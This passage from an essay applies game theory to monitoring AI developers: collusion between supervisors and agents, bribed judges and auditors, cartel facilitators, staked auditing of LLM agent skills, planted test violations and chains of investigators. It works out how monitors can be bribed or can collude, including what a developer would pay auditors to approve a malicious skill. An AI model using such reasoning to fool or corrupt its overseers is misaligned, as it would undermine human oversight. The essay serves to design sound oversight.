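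Tirole showed that the principal loses nothing by considering only contracts that leave the supervisor and the agent no reason to collude, because it could achieve the same results by paying the supervisor directly as by tolerating side deals. The threat of bribery can therefore be costly even when no bribery occurs, since the principal may be paying a great deal to prevent it.

In Tirole's model, the deal comes after the supervisor has found something. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a deal made beforehand, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look. In the running example, a monitor that agrees not to look also saves the inspection cost of 1, so the reward must be at least 4 instead of 3. If the monitor can excuse itself by claiming carelessness, which might halve its expected sanction to 2.5, the reward must be 6.5. Bac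 and Kucuksenel found that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost. This fits the example, where the extra reward of 1 equals the inspection cost.

Tirole's assumption that evidence cannot be forged also rules out extortion. The assumption is reasonable for a log file signed by a developer's own computers, but less so for an evaluator's judgment that a safety test was inadequate. The more a finding depends on judgment, the more a designer has to worry that the monitor will make false reports as well as hide true findings.

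### The judge who demands money

In the basic model by Milgrom and colleagues, the medieval judge makes no choices. An extension makes him a player who earns a small fee from each query about a trader's record. He may also demand a bribe from a trader with a clean record, threatening to tell the trader's next partner that the trader has an unpaid judgment.

A judge's extortion threat can fail even if the victim cannot warn anyone else. In one equilibrium, a trader who has never paid a bribe refuses, skips the query and loses one round of trade. The judge loses his fee and gains nothing, so he doesn't make the demand. Once a trader pays, the judge expects him to pay again and takes all his profits in every later round. The trader then has no reason to protect his reputation, so he cheats his next partner and ignores the judgment.

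The trader refuses to bribe the judge if he values future honest trade enough. Let an honest deal be worth 1, a query cost Q, and cheating an honest partner bring α. Refusing preserves future profits worth (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Paying a tiny bribe and then cheating brings almost α − Q once. The future profits must therefore be worth at least α − Q, compared with α − 1 when the judge is honest. In the paper's example where cheating pays seven times as much as an honest deal, the minimum discount factor rises from 0.9 to about 0.91. When cheating pays only twice as much and a query costs half the honest profit, it rises from 0.67 to 0.75.

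Milgrom and colleagues assume that the judge is bound to carry out his threat. If he is not, there is an equilibrium in which traders ignore him.

They leave open a harder case, in which a trader who does have an unpaid judgment may pay the judge to conceal it, cheat again and share the proceeds. This is the hidden report of the running example. A victim of extortion can punish the judge by withholding his business, but here the judge and the briber both gain, and the loss falls on the briber's next partner, who paid for a query and received a false answer. That partner may not realise the answer was false, because he cannot tell a first-time cheat from one whose record the judge has hidden.

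At the real Champagne fairs, merchants had some protection because they could choose between courts. Edwards and Ogilvie describe courts run by the counts, the towns and the church, and argue that competition between them gave each a reason to judge impartially. Court fees were the towns' only regular source of revenue, and the mayors' courts sometimes held 46 sessions a year. The priory court at Provins was known for quick judgments and modest fees. The counts also earned large revenues from the fairs, which corrupt courts would have put at risk.

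This kind of competition helps if those who choose the court want an impartial one, as a lender who might have to sue a borrower does. But developers who choose their own monitor may prefer a lenient one, a problem that also arises with auditors paid by the firms they audit.

### Protection for a fee

*Lawlessness and Economics*, by the economist Avinash Dixit, examines how people trade where the state does not enforce contracts, including through private enforcers who work for profit. Dixit's main example in *On Modes of Economic Governance* (2001) comes from Diego Gambetta's study of the Sicilian mafia. A cattle breeder expected the butcher to avoid paying, and the butcher expected the breeder to sell him a bad animal, so both paid a man called Peppe to act as an intermediary. Peppe charged 2 percent for information about the other side and more if he also guaranteed the deal.

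Such an intermediary has to persuade customers that he won't use what he knows against them. Two traders may meet only once, but each deals with the intermediary repeatedly, so he would lose future fees by cheating them. Lecture slides by Dixit (2007), *Economic Governance 2*, derive bounds on the fee from this. The two-developer game can illustrate these bounds, with payoffs of 4 each if both are honest, 2 each if both cheat, and 6 for cheating an honest partner. The game repeats with a new partner each time, and the discount rate r measures how quickly future payoffs lose value.

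An intermediary who sells only information can betray a customer by taking a bribe from the partner and vouching for him falsely. The partner would pay up to 2, his gain from cheating, but the intermediary would then lose the customer's fee in every later round. Staying honest is worth more to the intermediary if the fee is at least 2r. A customer who cheats gains 2 once and then gets 2 per round instead of 4 minus the fee, so he stays honest only if the fee is at most 2 − 2r. When r is 0.1, any fee between 0.2 and 1.8 keeps both the intermediary and the customer honest. When r is above 0.5, no fee does. Dixit notes that r is higher when intermediaries have short careers, so violent competition between rival mafias makes honest enforcement harder.

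An intermediary who also punishes cheats can charge more. He punishes anyone who cheats his customers but doesn't protect people who haven't paid. A trader without protection can't safely cheat or be honest, so he stays out of the market and gets 0. Customers will therefore pay up to 4, everything that honest trade brings them. If the intermediary charges 4, they end up with nothing, although each would have had 2 if nobody had hired him. A customer who alone stops paying doesn't gain, because his trading partners still have protection.

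A monopolist charges the upper limit on the fee, whereas traders who hire the intermediary jointly can hold the fee to the lower limit, which is 0.2 for the seller of information. Even a group with all the bargaining power shouldn't push the fee below that, because a monitor with too little to lose will betray its customers.

Staff rotation is a common remedy for corruption. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, list it among the ways to stop supervisors from growing too close to the firms they oversee. Rotation makes bribery harder because no court will enforce a bribe, so the parties need time to learn to trust each other. But it also shortens the long relationships that keep Dixit's intermediary and the medieval judge honest. Rotation therefore suits an agency whose inspectors answer to somebody else better than a monitor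 disciplined only by the prospect of losing customers.

### A monitor for a cartel

Dixit's condition keeps an intermediary loyal to its customers but doesn't protect people outside the deal, as the case of the Swiss consultancy AC-Treuhand shows. From the 1980s until 2000, makers of heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics, ran two cartels in Europe. A cartel is a cooperation game that harms the public. Playing "safe" in this game means keeping to the agreed high prices and quotas. The producers all gain if everyone does so, but each gains more by secretly undercutting the others.

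AC-Treuhand helped the producers keep to the agreement. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), it organised and took part in meetings, collected sales data and supplied them to the producers, offered to mediate when tensions arose, and encouraged compromises. The cartels divided the market by quotas, and without the sales data a member could have exceeded its quota unnoticed. The firm's general services included auditing reported figures at its clients' premises. The meetings took place at its offices in Zurich, according to PYMNTS's *Brussels Court of Justice Rules Against Cartel Facilitators*.

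The producers had a reason to hire an outside consultancy to police the cartel. European Law Blog's *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (2015) explains that a member who does the policing risks being classed as the ringleader, and a ringleader cannot get immunity by confessing.

The producers paid AC-Treuhand under service contracts, so its income depended on the cartels continuing. If it had told the authorities, it would have lost these clients and probably others who valued its discretion. The cartels' customers paid higher prices but paid AC-Treuhand nothing. In the terms of the running example, it had no reward for reporting to the public, and its expected sanction for silence was close to zero. It was harmful because it monitored effectively for the producers who hired it.

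The legal risk was small for a long time. The European Commission first fined AC-Treuhand in 2003, for its part in another cartel, among makers of organic peroxides, which had begun in 1971. The fine was only 1,000 euros, although the firm had stored secret cartel documents, as Courthouse News reported. The Commission accepted at the time that holding a consultancy liable was to some extent new. In 2009, it fined the firm 174,000 euros for each of the two heat stabiliser cartels, or 348,000 euros in all. That was about 0.2 percent of the fines in the case, which totalled 173 million euros according to the law firm K&L Gates.

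AC-Treuhand argued that the ban on cartels applied only to firms that traded in the market and restricted their own conduct there. The court disagreed, holding that the whole purpose of the service contracts was to help the producers fix prices and divide the market, and that the firm knew this. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2015) stressed that the service agreement was itself illegal. The ruling exposes later consultancies to fines, but EU law caps a fine at 10 percent of a firm's yearly turnover. A small consultancy that serves large producers can therefore lose at most a small fraction of what its clients gain.

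One of the producers eventually exposed the heat stabiliser cartels. Competition authorities encourage such confessions through leniency programmes, which usually spare the first member to come forward. Idowu and colleagues cite the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a cartel. A similar rule could be used against bribed monitors. Suppose immunity for the first party to confess raised the chance of a hidden report being discovered from a quarter to a half. The monitor's expected sanction would rise from 5 to 10. A developer facing a penalty of 8 would not pay a bribe that large, so the monitor would need no reward for honesty.

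A safety pact among developers has the same structure as a cartel, except that the public gains when the members keep their word. If the members hire and pay the monitor, it has an incentive to serve whatever they have agreed on. It would watch for a member that secretly rushes, since the others want to know, but it would have much less reason to reveal that all of them had quietly agreed to lower the standard.

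### Auditors who post a stake

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing design that makes monitors put up their own money. The design is for "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools that an AI agent can load. A malicious skill can make an agent steal data, and public marketplaces contain thousands of them.

In their system, at least five auditors must deposit tokens before they review a skill. Each auditor chooses its own method and votes "safe" or "unsafe". Votes are weighted by the auditors' reputations, and the skill enters the registry if at least 60 percent of the weight is for "safe". The developer pays for the audit, but a program distributes the money. It pays auditors who voted with the verdict and takes twice the base reward from those who voted against it. If a later review shows that an approved skill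 was malicious, the auditors who approved it also lose twice the base reward. Of this money, 30 percent goes to whoever supplied the evidence, 40 percent to the auditors who had voted "unsafe", and the rest to a common fund. Anyone whose challenge fails must pay for the new review, which discourages false accusations.

Shen and colleagues analysed a bribe as a game between one developer and one auditor, with all the other auditors voting truthfully. An auditor with full reputation earns the base reward of 0.56 tokens for a truthful vote and the bribe minus 1.12 tokens for a false one, so a truthful vote pays more unless the bribe exceeds 1.68 tokens. They assume that a rational developer would offer less than 1.12 tokens, and conclude that honest auditing is the only equilibrium.

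That conclusion depends on the other auditors being honest. One bribed vote wouldn't get a malicious skill approved, so a serious attacker would bribe several auditors. This changes the payoffs because the program judges auditors by the majority. Suppose five auditors have equal reputations and a developer bribes three. The skill is approved, the three collect 0.56 tokens each, and the two honest auditors lose 1.12 each. If a later review catches a quarter of such cases, a bribed auditor expects to lose 0.28. Before counting the damage to their reputations, a bribe slightly above 0.28 per auditor, or less than 1 token in total, would be enough. If a review exposes them, the two honest auditors share 1.34 tokens, which doesn't cover the 2.24 they lost together. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that dissenters may not recover their losses in full and rely on a reputation bonus to make up the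 difference.

The same payoffs can also lead auditors to skip inspections. If later reviews are rare and each auditor expects the others to vote "safe" without looking, each does best by doing the same.

Reputation is the main defence against these outcomes. A new auditor starts with 100 points out of 1,000, so its vote has little weight and it earns only a tenth of the base reward. It loses twice the base reward for a vote against the majority, so it has to agree with the verdict more than 95 percent of the time to break even. An auditor with full reputation has to agree only two thirds of the time. In simulated five-member committees where 40 percent of auditors were malicious, 0.84 percent of malicious skills got through. When new auditors started with 400 points instead, 7.89 percent got through.

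A second simulation ran for 600 rounds with 20 auditors, five of them malicious. It drew five of the 20 for each round. Each auditor started with 100 tokens. The table shows their average holdings at the end.

| Type of auditor | Tokens after 600 rounds |
|---|---|
| Always votes correctly | 189.25 |
| Votes correctly 80 percent of the time | 147.66 |
| Malicious, votes falsely half the time | 34.59 |
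| Malicious, votes falsely 70 percent of the time | 0 |

The malicious auditors in this simulation receive no bribes, so the table shows how much they lose by voting falsely, but not whether anyone would pay them enough to cover the loss. An auditor that votes falsely half the time ends up with about 155 fewer tokens than an honest one. It takes part in roughly 150 rounds and votes falsely in about 75 of them, so a bribe of a little over 2 tokens per false vote would make up the difference. A stolen password could easily be worth more than that to an attacker. The simulation also assigns auditors at random, whereas in the design auditors claim the tasks they want, so an attacker's accomplices could choose to audit the attacker's skill.

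Raising the stake would make bribes more expensive, but it would also penalize honest mistakes more heavily, because the program can't distinguish a bribed auditor from a mistaken one. When Shen and colleagues set the loss at four times the base reward, an auditor that was right 80 percent of the time lost 64.71 tokens over 600 rounds. When the loss was one and a half times the reward, auditors that were right only 65 percent of the time still made a profit. Shen and colleagues recommend two to three times the base reward to keep competent auditors in the system. They didn't base that range on how much a malicious developer stands to gain, which determines the largest bribe it would pay.

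## Who guards the guardian, and does the chain end?

The stakes that auditors deposit in Shen and colleagues' registry deter bribery only if a later review exposes the auditors who took bribes. The running example has the same gap, because someone other than the monitor has to uncover a quarter of the hidden reports, and that party has costs and temptations too. If a second monitor watches the first, a third has to watch the second, and so on without end. Assuming an exogenous enforcer ends this regress, but a modeller who treats the monitor as a player needs another reason for it to end.

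### Hurwicz's ways out

The Roman poet Juvenal, writing about husbands who put their wives under guard, asked who would guard the guards. A speaker in Plato's earlier *Republic* finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz (2007) contrasts the two views in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his Nobel lecture in economics.

Hurwicz argued that an equilibrium does not necessarily enforce itself, because it ensures only that no player gains by switching to another move that the rules allow. A bidder at an auction may have no better bid and still gain by bribing the auctioneer. Hurwicz therefore distinguished the game that the rules describe from the "true game", which includes illegal moves and their actual consequences. He first defined successful enforcement as making illegal moves less attractive than legal ones in the true game. He then weakened this definition, because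 even a law-abiding player may gain nothing by obeying when everybody else cheats.

Hurwicz granted that nobody has an infinite supply of guardians, but observed that people still enforce many rules tolerably well, and looked for reasons why. Some devices need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some people enforce rules because they believe in them. He called those who also have the power to correct others "intervenors", and thought that they existed but were rare. Where voters can dismiss the officials who supervise the police, the voters act as the top guardians, even though the police also guard the voters.

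Ambition can also motivate officials to police other enforcers. Hurwicz describes an agency where staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials ended this with a sting operation that advanced their own careers, and Hurwicz thought self-interest was enough to explain their actions. He gave Prohibition as an example of a rule that nobody managed to enforce.

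He also sketched a circle in which guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. The circle works if being watched makes a guard honest, but Strulovici (2021) disputes this in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* because guards have power over their own monitors. Suppose guard 1 steals from the treasure and pays guard 2 to keep quiet. Guard 3 should report guard 2, but guard 1 monitors guard 3 and can offer a clean report in return for silence.

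### Why would the leader pay?

In a 2006 lecture in Hurwicz's honour, Myerson (2009) argued that only promises of large future rewards can deter high officials from abusing their power. The monitor in the running example would hide a report for a bribe of 8 unless it had 32 to lose. A pension worth 32 would be enough if the leader withheld it from monitors that had taken bribes. But the leader would also save 32 by denying an honest monitor its pension, and a monitor that expects this will take the bribe.

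Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, modelled a ruler who needs captains to fight off challengers. The ruler promises them pay but is tempted to keep the money once the battle is over. Suppose he collects 120 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and he discounts the future at 10 percent a year. Rivals bring as many captains as he does, so he wins half of his battles.

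A ruler who pays nobody keeps all 120 but loses to the next challenger, so his position is worth 120/(0.1 + 0.2), or 400. A ruler who pays his captains 40 a year keeps 80 and survives half of the challenges, which is worth 80/(0.1 + 0.1), also 400. He can therefore credibly promise up to 40 a year in total, as long as cheating one captain would lose him the support of all of them.

If the captains have no contact with one another, a ruler who cheats one of them loses only that captain's support. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the captains on the field, the ruler gains by cutting any payroll above 24, so he can't credibly promise more. Myerson concluded that a ruler does better by gathering his captains in a court, where they would all learn of a broken promise. A single complaint could then move them all to what Myerson called a distrustful equilibrium, in which the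 captains expect no pay and don't fight, and the ruler has no reason to pay them.

The chain ends with the captains, who watch the ruler because their own pay is at stake. But they have no such reason to object when he cheats everybody else, so this arrangement protects officials better than the public. Myerson (2015), in *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy*, found that a prince who wants honest governors at the lowest cost should defer their rewards up to the most they can trust him to pay. In the long run, the governors can become an entrenched aristocracy with large claims on him and low turnover.

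Enforcers also need to expect their rewards from the institution they serve. Myerson (2024), in *Local Politics in Nations and Empires*, argues that a large state needs agents who expect national leaders to reward them for putting the state above their local connections. An inspector who hopes to work for a developer next expects a reward for putting that developer first.

### Testing the monitor with planted violations

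Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a solution that needs no second monitor. Ann owns a restaurant and has no time to check that the money in the till matches the bills, so she hires Bob to do it every night. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting, and a bonus for reporting no mismatch fails in the same way. A flat wage removes his reason to lie but doesn't give him one to count.

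Rahman's remedy is for Ann to secretly take money from the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob counts the till because he can't otherwise tell which report will get him paid.

In the running example, a principal such as a government would secretly tell a developer to rush one time in ten and waive the penalty for it. The monitor's pay would depend on whether its report matched the instruction.

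| Instruction to the developer | Monitor reports "safe" | Monitor reports "rush" |
|---|---|---|
| Be safe (nine times in ten) | 1.11 | 0 |
| Rush (one time in ten) | 0 | 10 |

Rahman's contract pays the monitor 1/μ for a correct "safe" and 1/(1 − μ) for a correct "rush", where μ is the probability that the developer's instruction is to be safe and payments are measured in units of the inspection cost. If μ is 0.9, these payments are about 1.11 and 10. A monitor that always reports "safe" without looking earns 0.9 × 1.11, or 1, on average, and one that always reports "rush" earns 0.1 × 10, also 1. A monitor that inspects is always right, so it earns 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of inspection. Any slightly larger payments make inspecting the best choice.

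Oddly, the contract pays a monitor nothing for reporting a real violation by a developer who was told to be safe. The monitor reports it anyway because it can't distinguish it from a planted violation, and reporting a planted one pays 10. With these numbers, honesty remains the best policy for a monitor that has looked, unless every developer disobeys. But real violations make looking less rewarding. If a fifth of the developers who should be safe rush instead, all the payments must rise by more than a quarter to keep the monitor looking.

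Rahman gives many real examples of tests for monitors. The US Transportation Security Administration tests baggage screeners by putting images of bombs on their screens. Government investigators have smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to test the patrols, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near their own officers.

The regress could still return if the monitor cheated in a way that no planted violation revealed. Rahman's main theorem deals with this. If the monitor's shortcut never changes the pattern of its reports, whatever the developers do, then the reports still expose rushers and nobody needs to prevent the shortcut. If the shortcut changes the reports in some situation, the principal can occasionally create that situation and set payments to deter the shortcut. This reasoning ends as long as the monitor has finitely many options.

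The theorem allows unlimited payments, however. Planting fewer violations makes each correct report of "rush" more expensive, so a principal who plants one in a hundred must pay 100 for it. When rushing is dangerous, asking developers to rush as a test is dangerous too. Rahman suggests asking for a harmless action instead, such as changing the colour of a worker's socks. That works only if the monitor has to do its real job to notice the change, because otherwise it will learn to check only the socks.

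Collusion is a more serious weakness, and Rahman acknowledges it. A developer instructed to be safe could reveal this to the monitor and then rush. The monitor would report "safe" without looking, collect its 1.11 and save the inspection cost of 1, and the developer would gain 2 with no risk of a penalty. Rahman replies that staying silent is still an equilibrium, which is true but not very reassuring when both sides gain by talking.

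The contract also needs a principal that keeps secrets and honors its promises. The monitor can't be the principal, since it would have to pay for good news with its own money. The developer can't be either, since it would be setting trick questions about itself. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, considers Rahman's approach well suited to repeated tasks if violations are easy to fake and the principal can commit itself and can't collude with those it tests. The chain then has only two links, but it still ends with an exogenous principal.

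### Closing the circle through the community

Acemoglu and Wolitzky found a way to discipline the enforcer without placing anybody above it. In their model, producers and enforcers meet in random groups each round. Each producer chooses how much to contribute, and contributions benefit everybody else in the group, including the enforcers. An enforcer can then punish a producer who shirks, but doing so lowers the enforcer's own payoff. In the basic version, everybody sees what happens in every group.

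An invented example shows what enforcers add. Each group has three producers and one enforcer. A producer who contributes x gives each of the other three members a benefit of 2√x. Players value the next round a quarter as much as the present one (δ = 0.25).

Suppose first that the enforcers do nothing, and that all producers stop contributing forever once anybody shirks. The largest contribution this threat can sustain is 1. Each producer then earns 3 per round, which is 2 from each of the other two producers minus its own contribution of 1. Shirking saves 1 now but forfeits 3 in every later round, a loss with a present value of 1.

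Now suppose that an enforcer punishes a shirker once, after which cooperation resumes, and that each unit the enforcer spends on punishment takes one unit from the shirker. If the enforcer fails to punish, all producers stop contributing for good. The largest sustainable contribution is now 4. A shirker saves 4 by not contributing and loses 4 to the punishment. The enforcer earns 12 per round from the producers' contributions, so its future earnings are worth 4 today, and it will spend up to 4 to protect them. Producers earn 4 per round instead of 3, and enforcers earn 12 instead of 6.

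Using both threats against producers weakens deterrence. Suppose that producers also stopped contributing for one round after each offence. The offender's loss from that round is worth 1 today. But the enforcer's reward for punishing falls from 4 to 1, because contributions resume a round later, so it will spend only 1 on the punishment. The offender loses 2 in total but saves 4 by shirking. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore find that the community should discipline the enforcers and leave them to punish the producers.

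This holds if enforcers can punish effectively. In the example, relying on enforcers alone is certain to be the best arrangement if each unit they spend on punishment lowers the offender's payoff by at least 1. In a very large population, about two thirds is enough. If each unit lowers the offender's payoff by only 0.4, enforcers can sustain a contribution of 0.64, less than the community sustains without them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky expect societies with better technology to rely more on specialised enforcers.

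Enforcers also make the system less fragile. If the community punishes every lapse by withdrawing cooperation, one mistake can start a collapse. With enforcers, a collapse requires a producer's mistake followed by an enforcer's. If each errs independently one time in a hundred, the chance of this happening falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. A hierarchy adds further protection because each level of enforcers can punish the level below, and the producers withdraw only if every level fails.

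The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the community will notice when an enforcer fails, which is hard when a regulator and a developer settle matters in private. Acemoglu and Wolitzky extend their results to several cases with less information, but producers must still learn something about the enforcer's conduct. The second is that the community will carry out its threat. Once an enforcer has let an offence pass, everybody would gain by agreeing to forget it and go on cooperating, and an enforcer who expects this has no reason to punish. Acemoglu and Wolitzky trace this objection to earlier work on such threats.

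### Letting a later relationship do the work

A single outsider can sometimes replace the whole community. After the two players in Shichijo's game have met once, a coin toss decides which of them plays a third person in each later round. Mutual cooperation gives each player 75 and mutual cheating gives each 45, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 100 and leaves the victim with 10. The discount factor is 3/4, and players see only their own games.

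Players learn of a betrayal through retaliation. If player 1 cheats player 2 in their only meeting, player 2 cheats the third player when they meet. The third player can't tell who cheated first, but responds by cheating both from then on, which punishes player 1.

With these payoffs, the plain version of this strategy narrowly fails. Cheating in every round is worth 188.125, compared with 187.5 for cooperating throughout, because the cheater gets 100 immediately and may get another 100 from the third person before that person learns of the cheating. The strategy would work if the discount factor were at least 0.753.

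Shichijo fixes this with a concession. If the coin picks one player for the second round and the other for the third, the player who had to wait may cheat the third person once without consequences. This gives a cooperative player a one in four chance of collecting 100 instead of 75, which raises the value of cooperating to 191.016. Cheating at the start is still worth at most 188.125. The third person accepts the bad round because accepting is worth 235 and refusing is worth at most 225.

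Nobody pays the third player to enforce anything, and nobody polices it. It punishes a player who has cheated it because that player will probably cheat it again. The example is fragile, since the gain from cooperating is less than 2 percent, and it requires the players to have dealings with no known end. It suggests looking for enforcers among those who will trade with both developers for years, such as a chip supplier, though the supplier would also have to be willing to lose a customer.

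### An endless chain of investigators

Perhaps the chain needs no end, as long as each monitor expects the next one to check its work. Strulovici tested this idea. The first investigator decides whether to look into a suspect, at a cost, and may miss the evidence even if the suspect is guilty. It then accuses the suspect or closes the case. If it accuses, a second investigator decides whether to check if the accusation had any basis, and either accuses the first of inventing it or closes the case. The chain continues as long as each investigator accuses the one before. Each accusation earns the accuser a reward and the accused a penalty. The investigators care only about their own payoffs.

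Honest work at each level requires two things:

- The reward for exposing the previous investigator must be at least as large as that investigator's penalty. Otherwise the two would agree on a bribe to keep the discovery quiet.
- The penalty for inventing an accusation, multiplied by the chance that the next investigator makes it stick, must be at least as large as the reward. Otherwise everybody would accuse without looking.

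These are the conditions that kept the monitor in the running example from hiding violations or inventing them, but now they link each level to the next. Suppose the developer's penalty is 8 and an invented accusation has a one in two chance of exposure. (False accusations of honest investigators would push the rewards higher still.)

| Investigator | Smallest reward for an accusation | Smallest penalty for inventing one |
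|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 32 | 64 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 8,192 |

Better detection only slows the growth in rewards. If the next investigator exposes four in five fabrications, the tenth reward is about 60 instead of 4,096, but the rewards still eventually pass any limit. Strulovici proved that if investigators sometimes miss the evidence and rewards have any upper limit, nobody in the chain investigates truthfully. At some level the budget can't cover the reward, so that investigator's report is worthless. The previous investigator then has no reason to fear exposure, and the problem spreads back to the first. Cooperation in a repeated game unravels in the same way when players know which round is last.

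The result depends on investigators who reason all the way down the chain. The case reaches the fortieth investigator only if 39 people in a row have accused their predecessors, and the second investigator may not care whether the treasury could pay so far ahead. The theorem is better evidence about what incentives can guarantee than about what real investigators will do. Accuracy also matters. When Strulovici lets later investigators check colleagues who closed a case as well as those who made accusations, his proof requires that the chance of detecting a false accusation and the chance of detecting shirking or a bribe add up to less than one. Using several investigators at each level might also make bribery harder.

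Even without bribery, a chain of enforcers fails if the evidence runs out. Strulovici's 2020 paper gives the example of an athlete's two blood samples. The laboratory that tests the last sample can report anything, because nobody can contradict it. The laboratory that tests the first sample knows this, so the second test gives it no reason to be truthful. The same reasoning applies to a thousand samples if each test uses one up. Any number of people can check a mathematical proof, however, so each checker's pay can depend on what later checkers find. An AI developer's safety claims would be more open to this kind of repeated checking if they rested on stored test results that others can reproduce, rather than on a visit to a laboratory that the developer can tidy up afterwards.

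Hurwicz's intervenors play a smaller role here. If everybody believes that the second laboratory cares about the truth, the first can be held to its report, even if the belief is mistaken. A chain of selfish monitors can therefore work if each thinks an honest monitor is likely enough to come later.

### When signatories punish one another

Developers could also do without a separate enforcer. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, two developers in a race decide whether to sign a safety pledge, which binds them only if both sign. Some signatories punish a partner who breaks the pledge, while others keep it but never punish.

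A careful developer moves at speed 1, and a cheat normally moves at 1.5. In the main scenarios, punishment lowers the cheat's speed by 1, to 0.5. If punishing lowers the punisher's own speed by 0.3, the punisher still moves at 0.7 and stays ahead. If it lowers the punisher's speed by 1, the punisher stops and the cheat goes on to win the prize.

When punishers lose little by punishing, signatories who punish become the most common type in the lower part of the dilemma zone, where the risk of disaster is moderate. At higher risks, developers are careful without signing. At low risks, where developers do best by rushing, most refuse to sign and rush unpunished. With no pledge, punishing all rushing at a similarly small loss to the punisher suppressed rushing even at these low risks, which the paper counts as over-regulation. The pledge works partly because it shows signatories whether their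 partner has signed. If the partner refuses, the signatory rushes too, so it doesn't fall behind by being careful alone. When punishers lose a lot by punishing, however, some developers sign and cheat.

When only two developers are racing, the punisher is defending its own position, but when there are more, punishment benefits everybody and each signatory would rather somebody else did it. Kaiping, Sluckin and Cox (2015), in *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games*, describe this as a second-order public good, meaning that the problem of getting parties to contribute to cooperation recurs as the problem of getting them to contribute to punishment.

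Punishment erodes because contributors who punish earn less than contributors who don't. Suppose ten developers each decide whether to put 1 into joint safety research, and the total triples in value and benefits all ten equally. Eight contribute and two don't, so each developer's share is 2.4. Four of the contributors also punish. Each of them loses 0.1 per offender and reduces each offender's payoff by 0.3.

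| Type of developer | Payoff with four punishers | Payoff with three punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes and punishes | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Contributes only | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Doesn't contribute | 1.2 | 1.5 |

With four punishers, contributing has a higher payoff than not contributing, but contributing without punishing has a higher payoff still. If one punisher notices this and stops punishing, the developers who don't contribute earn the most, and others begin to copy them. Kaiping and colleagues found that cooperation survives much better when the population consists of separate groups with migration between them. Compulsory transfers from cooperators to punishers also helped, but someone would have to collect them.

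Mahoney and Sanchirico (2003), in *Norms, Repeated Games, and the Role of Law*, reply that reluctance to punish is a problem for tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move), but not for every strategy that sustains cooperation. They propose "def-for-dev" (defect for deviate), in which players punish anyone who deviates, and failing to punish counts as deviating.

Suppose the repeated two-developer game is extended to several signatories who meet in pairs, and punishing a rusher lowers a signatory's payoff by 1. If a signatory doesn't punish, the others rush against it from then on, and it earns 2 per round instead of 4. It will punish if 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which requires a discount factor δ of at least one third. Staying safe requires a discount factor of at least one half, so any developer patient enough to stay safe is also patient enough to punish.

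Punishing signatories who fail to punish works only if the others can see who they are and the race is not about to end. Mahoney and Sanchirico raise another doubt, which they call the counterfactual problem. The strategy specifies what players should do after somebody breaks the rules, but in this equilibrium nobody does. If somebody does, the others learn that at least one player isn't following the strategy, yet they must go on believing that everybody will follow it from then on. Mahoney and Sanchirico conclude that law is needed to sustain cooperation, not only to help people reach it.

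### The equilibrium in which nobody enforces

Most of these arrangements also have an equilibrium in which enforcement never starts. In the example with producers and enforcers, if everybody expects no punishment, nobody contributes, so enforcers have no cooperation to protect and don't punish. Everybody earns 0, and no player can improve on that alone. Myerson's captains have their distrustful equilibrium, and Shichijo's three players can cheat from the first round. Strulovici notes that it is easy to construct an equilibrium in which investigators reveal nothing, even where honest investigation is possible.

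The good equilibrium often depends on the threat of the bad one. Myerson's ruler pays his captains, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky's enforcers punish, because a lapse would move everyone to the bad equilibrium. Eliminating the bad equilibrium would therefore remove their incentive to do so.

Payoffs alone don't determine which of the two a society gets. Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* illustrates this with a question from the economist Kaushik Basu: why does a visitor to a city pay the taxi driver after getting out of the car? The driver might start a fight, but he could threaten a passing pedestrian in the same way. Adding a policeman only raises the further question of why he would arrest a passenger who doesn't pay but not a pedestrian who refuses the same demand.

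Myerson imagines the fare of 20 dollars lying on the ground between the two. If one claims it and the other leaves, the claimant gets the 20 dollars. If both claim it, each loses 1 dollar for every minute they argue. In one equilibrium the driver always claims the money and the other person walks away, and in another the roles are reversed. In a third, each gives up at random, with about a 5 percent chance per minute. The argument then lasts almost ten minutes on average, and each person's expected cost from arguing equals their expected gain.

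The ride is already over, so the passenger and the pedestrian face the same payoffs. They behave differently because everyone shares an idea of who deserves the money, and each expects the other to act on it. Myerson draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who called such a point of shared attention focal. Putting a crown on one person's head can lead a group of strangers to choose that person as leader, without changing what anyone gains from the choice.

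An enforcer's authority depends on the same kind of expectation, so it can weaken when beliefs change. Strulovici points out that an honest investigator whom others believe to be corrupt can't discipline anybody, because nobody treats its findings as a test of other people's reports. If developers come to believe that a monitor takes bribes, enforcement can collapse even though the monitor is honest and its pay and powers haven't changed.

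## What happened when real monitors' incentives were changed?

People can also be right to expect little of a monitor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, regulators, environmental auditors and polluting plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the auditors' reports were unreliable. The economists then worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the auditors' incentives at some plants but not others, and measured both what the auditors reported and what the plants emitted (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

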